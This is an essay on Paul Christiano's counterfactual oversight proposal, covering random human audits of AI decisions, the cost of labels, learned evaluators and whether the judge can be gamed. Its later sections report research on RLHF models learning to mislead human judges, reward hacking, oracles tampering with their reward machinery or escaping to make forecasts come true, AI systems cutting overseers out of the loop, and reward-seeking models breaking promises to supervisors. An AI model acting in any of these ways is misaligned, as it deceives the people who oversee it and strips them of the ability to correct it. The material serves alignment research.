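# Can rare human feedback train aligned AI at acceptable cost?

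## Consulting a human on a small random share of decisions

Counterfactual oversight is a method for supervising an AI system with very little human labor. A person reviews a small, unpredictable share of the system's decisions, and the system acts in every case, reviewed or not, on its prediction of what that person would say. Paul Christiano, an American AI researcher, proposed the method in blog posts in 2015 and 2016 because careful human judgment, though it may be the best standard for how an AI should behave, is too slow and expensive to apply to millions of decisions.

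Christiano was then a doctoral student at Berkeley. According to the introduction to a podcast interview with him (Filan, 2021), he received a PhD in learning theory in 2017 and then researched alignment at OpenAI, where he came to run the language model alignment team. There he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI later used to train ChatGPT. He founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center in 2021 and returned to lead it in August 2026.

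Christiano described the contents of his blog as speculations on the design of safe and efficient AI systems, and the Future of Life Institute supported the work with a grant. Copies of the posts survive on Arbital, a reference website, without their original dates. Christiano last edited the index page, *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, on 2 February 2016. It lists the first of the two posts discussed here, so that post probably dates from the start of 2016 or earlier. The second post refers back to the first.

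Christiano's blog used "AI control" more broadly than researchers usually do now. Arbital's copy of *Scalable AI control* defines it as the problem of making AI systems do what people want from them, as well as they are able. Researchers now call that problem alignment and tend to reserve "control" for safeguards that should hold even if a system is misaligned. Christiano distinguished the terms in a post of 19 November 2016, *AI "safety" vs "control" vs "alignment"*, and later renamed the blog *AI Alignment*.

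Christiano wanted solutions that would keep working, and preferably work better, as AI systems became more capable. At the time he guessed that things would turn out fine without any special effort, and he treated his research as a hedge. He has since changed his mind. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he cited the continued difficulty of alignment and saw a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control in the very near term.

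### Training data, reward and policies

The method uses ordinary machine learning. Training data are the examples a system learns from. In supervised learning, each example comes with a correct answer, and training adjusts the system until its outputs match the answers. In reinforcement learning, the system tries different actions and receives a reward, a number that scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Both kinds of training produce a policy, a rule that takes a situation and returns an action.

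In Christiano's example, a developer builds a self-driving car by recording an expert's driving, training a model to predict the expert's actions, and having the car do whatever the model predicts. The car will never drive much better than a person. A human driver takes hundreds of milliseconds to react to brake lights, so a faithful copy will wait just as long, though it has no need to. If the developer instead rewards quick, smooth and crash-free trips, the car could learn to drive better than the expert.

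Somebody can write that reward down for driving, but for most of what people want from an AI, the reward has to come from a person's judgment. The *overseer* is the person, group or human with assistants whose judgment defines good behavior for the system. A *label* is one judgment by the overseer on one decision.

### The human in the counterfactual loop

People usually distinguish three levels of human supervision for autonomous machines. A fully autonomous trading system buys and sells assets with no supervision. With a human *in* the loop, a trading system makes the trades a person tells it to make. With a human *on* the loop, it trades by itself while a person watches and can override it.

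Full autonomy saves human labor, but it depends on somebody having stated the goal correctly in advance. Suppose the rule is to buy any asset whose price is expected to rise by tomorrow. The asset might be frozen by then, or the purchase might be illegal or politically awkward, and no short rule covers every such case. A human reviewing each trade would notice these problems but would slow every trade to human speed.

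Christiano adds a fourth kind in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*. The system consults a human very rarely, but always does what it predicts the human would have told it to do. Each decision goes as follows.

1. The system flips a biased coin that comes up heads with a small probability. Christiano's example is 0.001%, or one in 100,000. This probability is the *audit rate*.
2. On heads, the system sends the case to the overseer with whatever context the overseer needs. On tails, it sends nothing.
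3. Either way, the system predicts the judgment that the overseer would eventually give if the coin came up heads, and acts on that prediction.
4. If the coin did come up heads, the overseer's actual judgment arrives at some point and becomes a new piece of training data for the predictor.

The word "counterfactual" refers to step 3. On nearly every decision, the system acts on a prediction of what the overseer would have said if consulted. As long as the predictor cannot tell how the coin will land, it only has to forecast what the overseer will answer if the case is sent to them. Past consultations supply real examples of this. Christiano allows that a sufficiently good predictor might manage without any real consultations, for instance by predicting what a person named Bob would say if someone had trained him for the job, but he prefers to assume that some real consultations are necessary.

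Consulting a human on a small random share of decisions takes far less human time than reviewing them all. If a fleet of machines makes 10 million decisions, then at an audit rate of 0.001% the overseer can expect about 100 consultations, give or take ten or so. At half an hour each, these would take about 50 hours. Reviewing every decision with the same care would take 5 million hours, or about 2,500 people working full time for a year.

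The overseer can spend half an hour on a case partly because the system has already acted on its prediction. The label is used only to improve later predictions, so it can come minutes or weeks after the decision. An overseer with that much time makes fewer mistakes than one who has to answer in seconds, and can learn the background of a case when it comes up, without long training beforehand. Christiano mentions that the overseer could also be a group or, as an extreme case, a whole democracy, which could in principle vote on a few trades afterwards but never on each one as it happened.

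The audit rate has to stay above zero for two reasons. The first is that the overseer has to stay competent, and someone who steps in once a century may have forgotten what the job is. Christiano considers this a weak requirement because it applies to the person, not to each machine. One person could oversee a warehouse of thousands of machines by carefully reviewing a few decisions a day, or even a few a month.

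The predictor's need for training data is the more serious constraint, and it depends on how much the system already understands about people. Someone who has heard a colleague say "please be careful with those boxes" can guess how the colleague would feel about a plan that involves dropping them, without ever having seen boxes dropped. A sophisticated AI could use similar indirect evidence and need very few labels. A weak one may have to consult the overseer regularly, although many similar machines can share the labels and split the cost. The number of labels real systems need has to be measured, and the cost example above assumes that 100 are enough.

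### Why checked and unchecked decisions are alike

None of this would help if the system behaved well on the hundred cases that somebody looked at and badly on the other 10 million. Christiano addresses that worry in the second post, Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. Here the overseer rates what the system did instead of advising it on what to do. The overseer still sees only a random subset of cases, and the system learns from the ratings while it works.

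Christiano's argument requires that the learner be unable to predict which decisions will be checked. Otherwise it could earn perfect labels by behaving well only on those decisions, and the labels would not show how it behaved on the rest. Christiano doubts that this requirement is hard to meet in practice, and he would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographically secure random number generator to choose the decisions.

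The check must also not change the case being checked. Christiano's design ensures this by choosing which cases to label only after the learner has acted. If the overseer instead answered immediately whenever the coin came up heads, and the system followed that answer, the overseer would make the checked decisions and the predictor would make the rest. Good results on the hundred checked decisions would then be no evidence about the others. A consultation can also change a case in more ordinary ways. If warehouse staff tidy up whenever a reviewer asks for the camera footage, the reviewer won't learn what the warehouse is usually like.

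With those two conditions in place, the result takes one line of probability. Let *q* be the score that the overseer would give a decision if asked. The learner settles on its action, and so on *q*, without any information about how the coin lands. The coin and *q* are therefore independent, and

E[*q* | heads] = E[*q* | tails].

The average quality of checked decisions equals the average quality of unchecked ones, up to sampling noise, which matters when few decisions are checked. If the overseer approves of 90 decisions out of 100, the approval rate over all 10 million is probably between 84% and 96%. But the argument holds however clever the learner is, and it does not require the future to resemble the past.

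Learning has to continue after deployment for a different reason. The equality would also hold for a system that had stopped learning, but the overseer could then only measure its performance. As the world changed, the scores would decline and nothing would correct the system. With continued training, each new label comes from the cases the system faces now and moves its behavior toward what the overseer wants in those cases.

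In the usual workflow, by contrast, a developer collects and labels a dataset, trains a system on it once, and deploys the result. Christiano lists two well-known problems with this. The task may change over time, making old data less relevant, and the data may contain spurious correlations that later fail to hold. For example, if every sound purchase in a company's records happened to carry one manager's signature, a system trained once on those records may learn to approve anything with that signature, and would keep doing so after the manager started signing bad purchases. Under counterfactual oversight, a human would eventually review some of those bad purchases. Another difference matters more as systems become more capable. Training on a fixed dataset ends on a particular day, so a system could in principle behave well before that day and badly after it, using anything that distinguishes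 the two periods, even the date. When any decision may become training data, there is no such boundary for the system to detect.

Good practitioners already keep collecting data after deployment and try to make their training data resemble real use. Christiano presents counterfactual oversight as taking both habits to their limit, not as a radical change. He expects it to be overkill in most cases, but he wanted to know whether a nearly watertight version exists at an acceptable cost, because the cheaper versions that people actually build could then be compared with it. He had expected that training processes involving humans could at best give a powerful AI auxiliary information, and could not be part of the definition of correct behavior. After working through the question, he thought the narrow forms of this worry were largely answered.

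However, the guarantee only compares checked and unchecked decisions as the overseer would judge them. If the overseer is mistaken or has been fooled by the system, the labels on the checked decisions are wrong, and labels on the rest would have been equally wrong.

The guarantee also doesn't mean that the learner has learned enough. If the checked decisions are poor, the unchecked ones are just as poor. At this audit rate, only one decision in 100,000 is labeled, so a learner that needs 20 negative labels to drop a bad habit will have acted on it about 2 million times. Dai (2019), explaining a closely related scheme in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, similarly warns that a system built with current techniques might perform very badly, possibly in a malign way, while it is still adjusting to a change.

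We also can't learn much about any single decision from an average. One disastrous choice among 10 million barely changes the average, and the overseer has a one in 100,000 chance of seeing that choice.

### What Christiano conceded

Christiano concedes that nobody can guarantee good enough predictors for the systems people will build. But he argues that the predictor never needs superhuman ability, so adequate ones should exist by the time AI reaches broadly human level. He also argues that if the predictor is strong, the system fails only when the predictor is wrong or when real human oversight would also have allowed the failure.

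He makes a bolder claim about weak predictors, that they may make mistakes a human overseer would have caught but will not fail because their preferences differ from the overseer's. This seems hasty. Dai asks whether an imperfect attempt to predict a human could end up predicting a human-like agent with non-human values, in which case a prediction error would also be a difference in preferences. The coin would reveal this problem if it affected behavior often, but would not prevent it.

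Christiano proposes a way to test predictors in some settings. Developers can record the circumstances of a decision, have people deliberate about it at length, and check whether the AI or a human who had to decide on the spot came closer to the outcome of that deliberation. If the AI came closer, Christiano thinks the objection to automated decisions becomes much weaker. He applies this even to autonomous weapons, where he would accept a system that passed the test as a legitimate response to the most common human rights concerns. He worries more that such weapons could make killing much cheaper and less risky for the side that uses them, a problem that better prediction does not address.

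Christiano's last concession applies to every form of oversight. A flexible autonomous system with a motive to cut the human out of the loop would have many opportunities to do so. It could interfere with the communication channel, the human's understanding of the situation, or the code that responds to the human's judgment. Christiano considers the predictor a minor addition to this long list of points of failure. He also expects some benefit, since oversight that takes little human effort lets people examine a system's plans in finer detail, including plans to cut them out. But any successful approach has to make cutting the human out impossible or, more likely in his view, leave the system with no motive to try, and random checks do not achieve either. Dai lists this as an open problem, because a training process that scores a model on predicting labels may still produce a model that aims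 at something else.

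## How many human judgments training needs, and what they cost

The estimate of 50 hours for overseeing 10 million decisions was based on the assumption that 100 labels are enough for a system to learn what its overseer wants. In experiments since 2017, researchers have usually needed thousands, and for some tasks tens of thousands. Whether that is affordable depends on how much care goes into each label. A crowdworker's quick comparison costs about a dollar, while half an hour of a lawyer's time can cost $200.

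### Why people have to keep judging

In image classification, people label a set of photographs once, and developers can train any number of models on it because the correct labels don't depend on the model. Christiano explains in Arbital's *Efficient feedback* why judgments of a system's own behavior can't be reused in the same way.

His example is a system that answers questions. A developer could collect human answers and train the system to imitate them. That dataset is reusable, but imitation doesn't reward a good answer that differs from the human one, so the system has the same limits as the self-driving car that copies an expert. Alternatively, a person could score the system's own answers. Those scores apply only to those answers, and another system, or the same system after more training, will give different ones, so people have to keep scoring. If the system also acts in the world,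 its actions lead it into situations that another system would never have met, and old labels don't cover them.

Christiano suggests three ways to get more out of each judgment. A developer can train a *learned evaluator*, a model that predicts the overseer's labels, and use its predictions to train the system while the overseer keeps labeling a few new cases. The developer can also use *active learning*, which selects cases for labeling that look informative. In *semi-supervised learning*, the system learns from a little labeled data and a lot of unlabeled data. Active and semi-supervised learning were already standard research topics, but Christiano did not think existing techniques were good enough for his purposes.

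### Counting the cost of a label

In a post of 6 May 2016, Christiano turned this into a research problem that he called *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, such as one game or one delivery. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner receives a reward for every episode. In the semi-supervised version, it receives the reward for only some episodes, but developers still want it to do well in all of them. In the random-label variant, each episode has the same fixed chance of being labeled with its reward, as in counterfactual oversight. In the active variant, the learner chooses when to request a label.

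Christiano proposed measuring the total cost as

*N* + 1000*F*,

where *N* is the number of episodes and *F* is the number of labels. One label therefore costs as much as 1,000 episodes. If a learner needs 100,000 episodes and sees the reward in 1% of them, the cost is 100,000 + 1,000 × 1,000, or 1.1 million units. If it sees the reward every time, the cost is 100.1 million, about 91 times as much.

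This saving depends on learning something from the unlabeled episodes. Suppose a learner ignores them and still needs 100,000 labeled ones. At a 1% labeling rate, it has to run 10 million episodes, for a total of 110 million units, which is worse than labeling everything. A learned evaluator is one way to avoid this, because it can estimate the reward for every episode the overseer skipped.

Later in 2016, Christiano and several co-authors suggested an easy first experiment. A learner would practice simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, but see its reward on only a random 10% of episodes. The experiment would test whether it could learn nearly as quickly as it would if it saw its reward on every episode.

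In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues reported a much more ambitious test with real people in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one, taking three to five seconds per pair. A learned evaluator predicted their choices, and the agent trained on its predictions. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

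On the eight robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. The seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, agents improved substantially on most of them, but the one playing Qbert never got past the first level. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task that had no reward function, using 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

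These numbers are encouraging, but a three-second look at a clip is very different from the careful review Christiano had in mind. The experiment also confirmed that labels become less useful as training goes on. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies.

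### Fewer labels for language models

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) studies the same problem in language models, ten years after Christiano's posts. It compares ways of training a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. In the baseline, a judge compares pairs of responses from the original model, and the researchers fit an evaluator to all those choices, then train the model against it. The new method updates both the evaluator and the model after every 64 choices, so the judge compares responses from the current model.

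They also select which comparisons the judge sees. For each prompt, the model writes sixteen responses, and 100 slightly different evaluators predict which response the judge would prefer in each possible pair. The judge sees the pair on which these predictions vary most. With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method matched what the baseline achieved with 200,000.

A larger model, rather than people, made all of those choices. Google DeepMind had trained it on human preferences, and it also scored the final results. People may be harder to learn from. In the 2017 robotics tasks, human labels were sometimes as useful as simulated ones and sometimes only half as useful. If they were half as useful here, training would need 40,000 labels instead of 20,000.

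Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels with their method would match a billion with the baseline, a 1,000-fold gain. They had only 200,000 training prompts, so the projection extends the baseline's curve to 5,000 times that number. Unlike the tenfold saving, which they measured, the 1,000-fold saving is a guess based on the curve's shape.

### Over-optimization and fresh labels

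A learned evaluator only approximates the overseer. Early in training, outputs that the evaluator scores highly usually score highly with the overseer too. But training rewards any output that raises the evaluator's score, including outputs the evaluator overrates by mistake, and eventually the system may raise its score mainly by finding more of these mistakes. The evaluator's score then keeps rising while the overseer's own score falls, which is called *over-optimization*.

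Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tried to save labels without running into this problem. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in alignment research. A stronger Claude model served as the expert, writing a detailed critique and giving a score out of 100. The learned evaluator was based on the same model that was being trained, so it was much weaker than the expert.

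They alternated between training the system against this evaluator and improving the evaluator with new feedback from the expert on the system's latest work. Some methods put the feedback into the evaluator's instructions, for example as a grading rubric. Others fine-tuned the evaluator, training the model itself further to reproduce the expert's judgments.

As a benchmark, Ye and Benton trained each model directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 labels. That raised the expert's average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. The table gives the share of this improvement that the cheaper methods recovered.

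| Model and task | How the evaluator used feedback | Improvement recovered | Expert labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, stories | In its instructions | up to 35% | 50 times fewer |
| Qwen3-8B, stories | Fine-tuning, smaller datasets | about 80% | up to 20 times fewer |
| Qwen3-8B, stories | Fine-tuning, largest dataset | 100% | 3 times fewer |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, research plans | In its instructions | about 35% | 30 times fewer |
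| Claude Haiku 4.5, research plans | Fine-tuning | 100% | 10 times fewer |

Adding expert feedback to the evaluator's instructions did not improve the result for Haiku. The evaluator recovered 35% with the feedback and 39% with only the grading prompt the expert used. For Qwen, the grading prompt alone recovered 8%. Haiku seems to have been a decent judge of research plans to begin with.

The prompting methods used most of their labels to choose a rubric and monitor training, rather than to teach the evaluator. Ye and Benton needed only ten graded examples to write a rubric, but they used 800 labels in the story task and 960 in the research task to find out which of several candidate rubrics agreed best with the expert. After every 50 steps of training, they collected another 100 labels to see whether the expert's score had started to fall. They checked this often because they found over-optimization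 difficult to reverse. A developer who budgets only for the labels that a system learns from will therefore underestimate the cost, perhaps badly.

Fresh labels helped most when they were used to fine-tune the evaluator, where later updates kept adding to the benefit. When they were used to revise a rubric, the first update helped somewhat and later ones did very little. Ye and Benton tested this by retraining the original Qwen model several times, each time against an evaluator from a different stage. Training against the evaluator that had seen only the original model's stories did not recover the full improvement, but training against evaluators that had also learned from the expert's judgments of later stories did.

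The kind of label mattered too. When Ye and Benton kept the expert's scores but discarded the written critiques, the system over-optimized within 200 steps after every update. This fits Christiano's preference for slow, careful judgments, since an overseer who spends half an hour on a case can explain the verdict. The evidence comes from two tasks, with only one or two runs per method, and the expert was a language model.

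In the story task, about 3,000 labels were roughly 50 times fewer than full supervision would use, so 20 times fewer would be about 7,500, still far more than 100. At Christiano's example audit rate of one decision in 100,000, a system would have to make about 750 million decisions before the overseer had provided that many labels. A very widely used system could do that. Most others would need a much higher audit rate, at least at the start, or a predictor that was already good at predicting human judgments before its first consultation.

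### What labels cost

*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), a Georgia Tech paper, estimates that a human comparison costs about $1.30, based on what an earlier project paid its crowdworkers. A synthetic comparison, in which one language model writes a conversation with two possible replies and another picks the better reply, costs about $0.01 for general helpfulness and $0.02 for summaries. Almost all of that cost comes from judging, because the judge votes 32 times on each pair.

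The researchers then spent equal amounts of money on human and synthetic comparisons and used them to train three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For helpfulness, $1,000 bought 769 human comparisons or nearly 100,000 synthetic ones. Synthetic data did at least as well as human data at every budget where they tried both. But its benefits mostly levelled off after the first few hundred dollars, probably because every example came from the same small model and the same judge. Models trained on human data improved slowly but kept improving as spending rose. At $13,000, the best human dataset beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three models, though human data never caught up on summarization.

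Banerjee and colleagues tried splitting $13,000 between human and synthetic labels, with 95% to 99% going to human labels. The mixture did worse than the better single source in nearly every case. For one model, every mixed summarization run won between 52% and 56% of its comparisons, against 59% for human data alone and 72% for synthetic data alone. The researchers suspect that each source dilutes the other. Synthetic labels are so cheap that even when 95% of the money goes to human labels, the helpfulness data has about seven synthetic examples for every human one.

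I don't think this settles whether Christiano's method works. The human labels came from existing datasets, so nobody judged the trained model's latest answers, which is where he expected human feedback to matter. A language model also decided which answers won, although it agreed with two human checkers about as often as they agreed with each other.

The $1.30 price covers only a quick opinion. Recruiters for AI developers now offer attorneys $400 an hour to teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). At that rate, a half-hour review costs $200, so the 7,500 labels from the story example would cost $1.5 million from lawyers, compared with about $10,000 from crowdworkers.

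For a leading developer, $1.5 million is a small sum. Mercor, a company that hires professionals to produce training data and evaluate models, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, which cites The Information. About 91% of that came from developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. Mercor paid roughly two thirds of its revenue to its contractors. The six largest Chinese AI labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling firms, according to a Forbes estimate in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

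Only part of this money pays for judgments of a model's behavior. Many professionals instead write example questions, ideal answers and detailed grading criteria. One such task can take hours, according to workers in 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026). Still, the spending shows that developers will pay for careful human work on a large scale when they expect it to produce better models. Christiano's proposal does not need a bigger budget than that, at least for one task. Nobody has measured how the cost grows when a single system does thousands of different tasks.

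### Random or chosen labels

Active learning could cut costs further, but it selects which cases people check. Unlike random checks, checks on selected cases don't show how the system behaves on the decisions that nobody looked at.

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions. The evaluator is unsure about 1,000 of them, and the overseer would reject 40% of those. The evaluator is confident about the other 9,000, and the overseer would reject 2% of those, so the true rejection rate is 5.8%. If the developer sends only the unsure cases to the overseer, the developer will estimate a rejection rate of 40% from the labels. The overseer will also never see the 180 bad decisions that the evaluator was confident about, which are the evaluator's most dangerous mistakes because nothing flags them.

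Statisticians have a standard repair. The developer gives every decision *i* some known probability *p*ᵢ of receiving a label, higher for the cases that look informative but never zero. Let *q*ᵢ be the score the overseer would give, and let *L*ᵢ be 1 if the overseer labels the case and 0 otherwise. Each label then counts 1/*p*ᵢ times. Since *L*ᵢ equals 1 with probability *p*ᵢ, whatever the score, the weighted average is right in expectation:

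E[(1/*n*) Σ *L*ᵢ*q*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ] = (1/*n*) Σ *q*ᵢ.

In the example, the developer might label half of the unsure cases and 1% of the confident ones, about 590 in all. This gives the developer more information about the unsure cases but a less precise estimate of the overall rejection rate. The standard error is about 1.35 percentage points, compared with 0.96 for 590 labels chosen at random from all the cases. The estimate is less precise because each rejection among the confident cases counts 100 times, so finding one more or one fewer moves the estimated rate by a full percentage point.

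That trade is worth making only if chosen labels teach the system much faster than random ones, and researchers disagree about whether they do. The clearest gains come from a simulation in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025), where 100 imaginary items had hidden values to be estimated from noisy comparisons. The best selection method used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, and random pairs needed more than 17,500 to give better results. But the simulation involved no people or language models, and its items stayed fixed, whereas a language model's answers change throughout training.

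*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) found a smaller benefit with real language models. A group of evaluators picked the best of 20 responses to each prompt. If they disagreed, the prompt went to the judge, which was again a model. If they mostly agreed, their own prediction served as the label. On one small Qwen model, this method used 31,500 judge labels and scored higher on a separate test than ordinary training without selection, which used 64,000. A version that sent the same share of prompts to the judge at random did worse on average at every label budget, so the gain did not come merely from using fewer labels.

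Other researchers found almost no benefit from selecting examples. Ye and Benton tried giving their evaluator the examples on which its grades varied most, or on which it disagreed most with the expert, and neither worked better than random examples. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested selection on language models with up to 7 billion parameters and found no consistent improvement in how often the judge preferred their answers. Selection also made each round of training take about 20 times as long. It did help one model, Gemma-2B, which sometimes lost much of its general ability when trained on randomly chosen examples. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues found that choosing the clips on which their evaluators disagreed worsened results on some tasks.

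The results may differ because the teams measured uncertainty differently. Singhal and colleagues, like Google DeepMind, used a group of evaluators that kept learning from new labels, while the teams with null results relied on a single model's uncertainty or on a few examples in a prompt. But the 2017 experiment also used a group of evaluators and got mixed results, so this difference can't fully explain the findings.

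Whether it is worth using more computing time to save labels also depends on the price of a label. Using twenty times the computing time isn't worthwhile to save some $1.30 comparisons, but it could be to save $200 reviews. Even then, a developer can train on labels for chosen cases and keep a separate random sample for measurement. Ye and Benton, for example, drew the cases for their routine over-optimization checks at random. In the example with 10,000 decisions, 200 random labels would estimate the rejection rate to within about three percentage points either way, however the developer picked the rest.

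## Whether the judge can be gamed, and amplification as the reply

Random checks measure the overseer's opinion of a system's behavior, and training rewards anything that improves that opinion. Christiano illustrated the danger with a reward button. A user presses the button when an agent does something good, and training makes the agent do whatever leads to presses. Helping the user leads to presses, but so does deceiving the user about what happened, and an agent that can reach the button can press it itself.

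Christiano proposes replacing the button press as the reward with the verdict of a slower, more reliable evaluation. The developer treats this verdict as the *ground truth* about how well the agent did. An investigator might interview the user, go through recordings and check who pressed the button. This takes too much work to do in more than a few episodes. In the others, a press is just evidence about what the investigator would have concluded. If investigators gave low scores whenever a press followed a lie, such a press predicts a low score, and the agent gains nothing by lying to get it.

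The obvious objection is that the agent is now being trained to please the investigator, who can also be fooled. More labels don't fix this. Suppose a system answers 60% of questions correctly, and the investigator approves 90% of the correct answers and 65% of the wrong ones. The approval rate is then 80%. A hundred labels would estimate that rate to within about eight percentage points and a million to within a tenth of a point, but the investigator still wouldn't know that only 60% of the answers are correct. Training on these labels could make the problem worse by teaching the system to make its wrong answers as convincing as its correct ones, which would raise its approval rate to 90% with no improvement in accuracy.

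Christiano used the researcher Daniel Dewey's term *reward engineering* for the task of designing an evaluation in which an agent's best strategy for scoring well is to behave well. This can fail if the judge doesn't know something the agent knows, or is influenced before giving the label. Training can also lead the agent to exploit a flaw in the judge without intending to. These problems need different defenses.

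### What the judge doesn't know

A judge can be smarter than the agent and still know less about a particular action, because the agent did the work of choosing it. Christiano called this the *informed oversight* problem.

Arbital's *Informed oversight* gives an example based on Sudoku. An agent finds one of a puzzle's many solutions, fills in some of the squares and hands in the incomplete grid. It deserves a high score if the grid can still be completed. The judge is better at Sudoku and can easily find other solutions, but most of them don't match the squares the agent filled in. The judge could search for a matching solution on a small grid, but this may be impractical on a very large one. If so, the judge can't distinguish a grid that can be completed from one that only looks plausible.

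A comment on the page points out an easy fix for this case. The agent can submit its full solution along with the partial one, and the judge only has to check the rows, columns and boxes. But some good actions have no such proof. If the task is to draw a cat without hiding a secret message in the pixels, an agent can prove that a picture contains a message by decoding it, but has no short way to prove that a picture contains none. The judge needs to hear the arguments against an action, and the agent that chose the action may be the only one that knows them. However, rewarding the agent for revealing problems with its own work could lead it to choose actions with many problems to reveal.

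Christiano preferred to let the judge see how the agent arrived at its action. He hoped that tricks aimed at a judge's biases would work only on a judge who didn't know how the agent had come up with them. A judge could also refuse to approve anything they don't understand. But some actions reliably work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and a system that had to avoid them all would be less competitive than one that didn't.

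### Influencing the judge before the label

In AI safety, an oracle is a system that only answers questions. Suppose investors trust an oracle that forecasts a company's share price every morning. If it forecasts a collapse, they sell, and the price collapses. The forecast is accurate only because people acted on it, and training that rewards accuracy would encourage more forecasts like it.

The *counterfactual oracle*, designed by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, removes this incentive. On randomly chosen days, nobody reads the forecast. It stays in protected memory until the evening, when a program compares it with the actual price and uses the error to train the oracle. On other days, investors read the forecast, but the oracle isn't trained on the result. Training therefore rewards the oracle only for predicting what the price will be if nobody reads the forecast.

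In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Dai equates counterfactual oracles with Christiano's scheme, which also chooses its training cases at random. Counterfactual oracles add a crucial requirement that the output must not causally influence the label. People writing the label may look at the question but not at the oracle's answer.

Dai first wrote that these precautions would rule out both self-fulfilling forecasts and tampering with the reward, but later retracted this in a note. The researcher Alex Turner had objected that the program computing the error runs on a physical machine, which a capable system might interfere with. A model trying to forecast the price accurately and a model trying to make the machine record a small error would behave identically in training until the second found a way to tamper. Dai then noticed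 that even the first model could be dangerous, because if it escaped its protected memory, it could make its forecast accurate by moving the price. The developer needs a model that ignores its own influence on the label even when it has some, and Dai doubted that training would easily converge on such an unnatural kind of agent.

An oracle might also start giving answers that suit a hostile party if it expects that party to take over its training signal. A commenter on Dai's post points out that several firms might each run a counterfactual oracle. On days when one firm hides its forecast, investors still read the other firms' forecasts, so the oracles could learn self-fulfilling forecasts from one another.

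For Christiano's purposes, the main limitation is that the defense works only if the judge never sees the output. An overseer can write down what they would have done without reading the system's proposal, and the system can be scored on how closely it matched. But this rewards imitation and gives no credit for an answer better than the overseer's own. To reward a better answer, the overseer has to read it, and it can then mislead them. Choosing the checked cases at random doesn't help, because a misleading answer can still mislead the overseer when it is checked.

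### Flaws that training finds by accident

An agent doesn't need to understand its judge to exploit it. In a 2016 example, a boat in a racing game learned to circle and hit the same targets over and over, because that scored more points than racing. Training reinforced whatever raised the score, even though the boat had no concept of a score.

The same thing can happen when the judge is a person. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained two models with about 7 billion parameters using standard reinforcement learning from human feedback. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. The researchers asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the outputs, allowing three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. They knew the correct answers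 in advance, so they could tell when the judges were wrong.

The researchers trained the question-answering model twice, once against an evaluator trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and once against an evaluator trained on general preferences collected on a public chatbot website. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, which resembled the checks the students tended to write. In all three cases, approval went up while correctness barely changed.

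| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The judges put slightly more effort into checking the trained model's programs than the original's, spending 558 seconds against 540 and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and often passed all of a judge's tests. When answering questions, the trained model had become better at inventing evidence and at defending a wrong answer with consistent arguments.

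When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem. It also supports Christiano's emphasis on a better ground truth, since the same training method worked well with a reliable one. But the judges had only minutes, and Christiano wanted to give them half an hour or more. The experiment doesn't show how much of the effect would remain if judges had that much time.

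### Models that aim at the grader

More recent models can think explicitly about how they will be scored. A model is *reward-seeking* if it works out what the grader will reward and acts on that. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward hacking, which is getting a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend. The racing boat was reward hacking but not reward-seeking. A model can also be reward-seeking without reward hacking, for example if a coding model considers cheating on its tests, decides that a grader would probably notice, and solves the problem properly.

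Such a model is hard to tell from a well-intentioned one because both do what the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

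They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so its honesty depended much more on what it had learned the grader rewarded.

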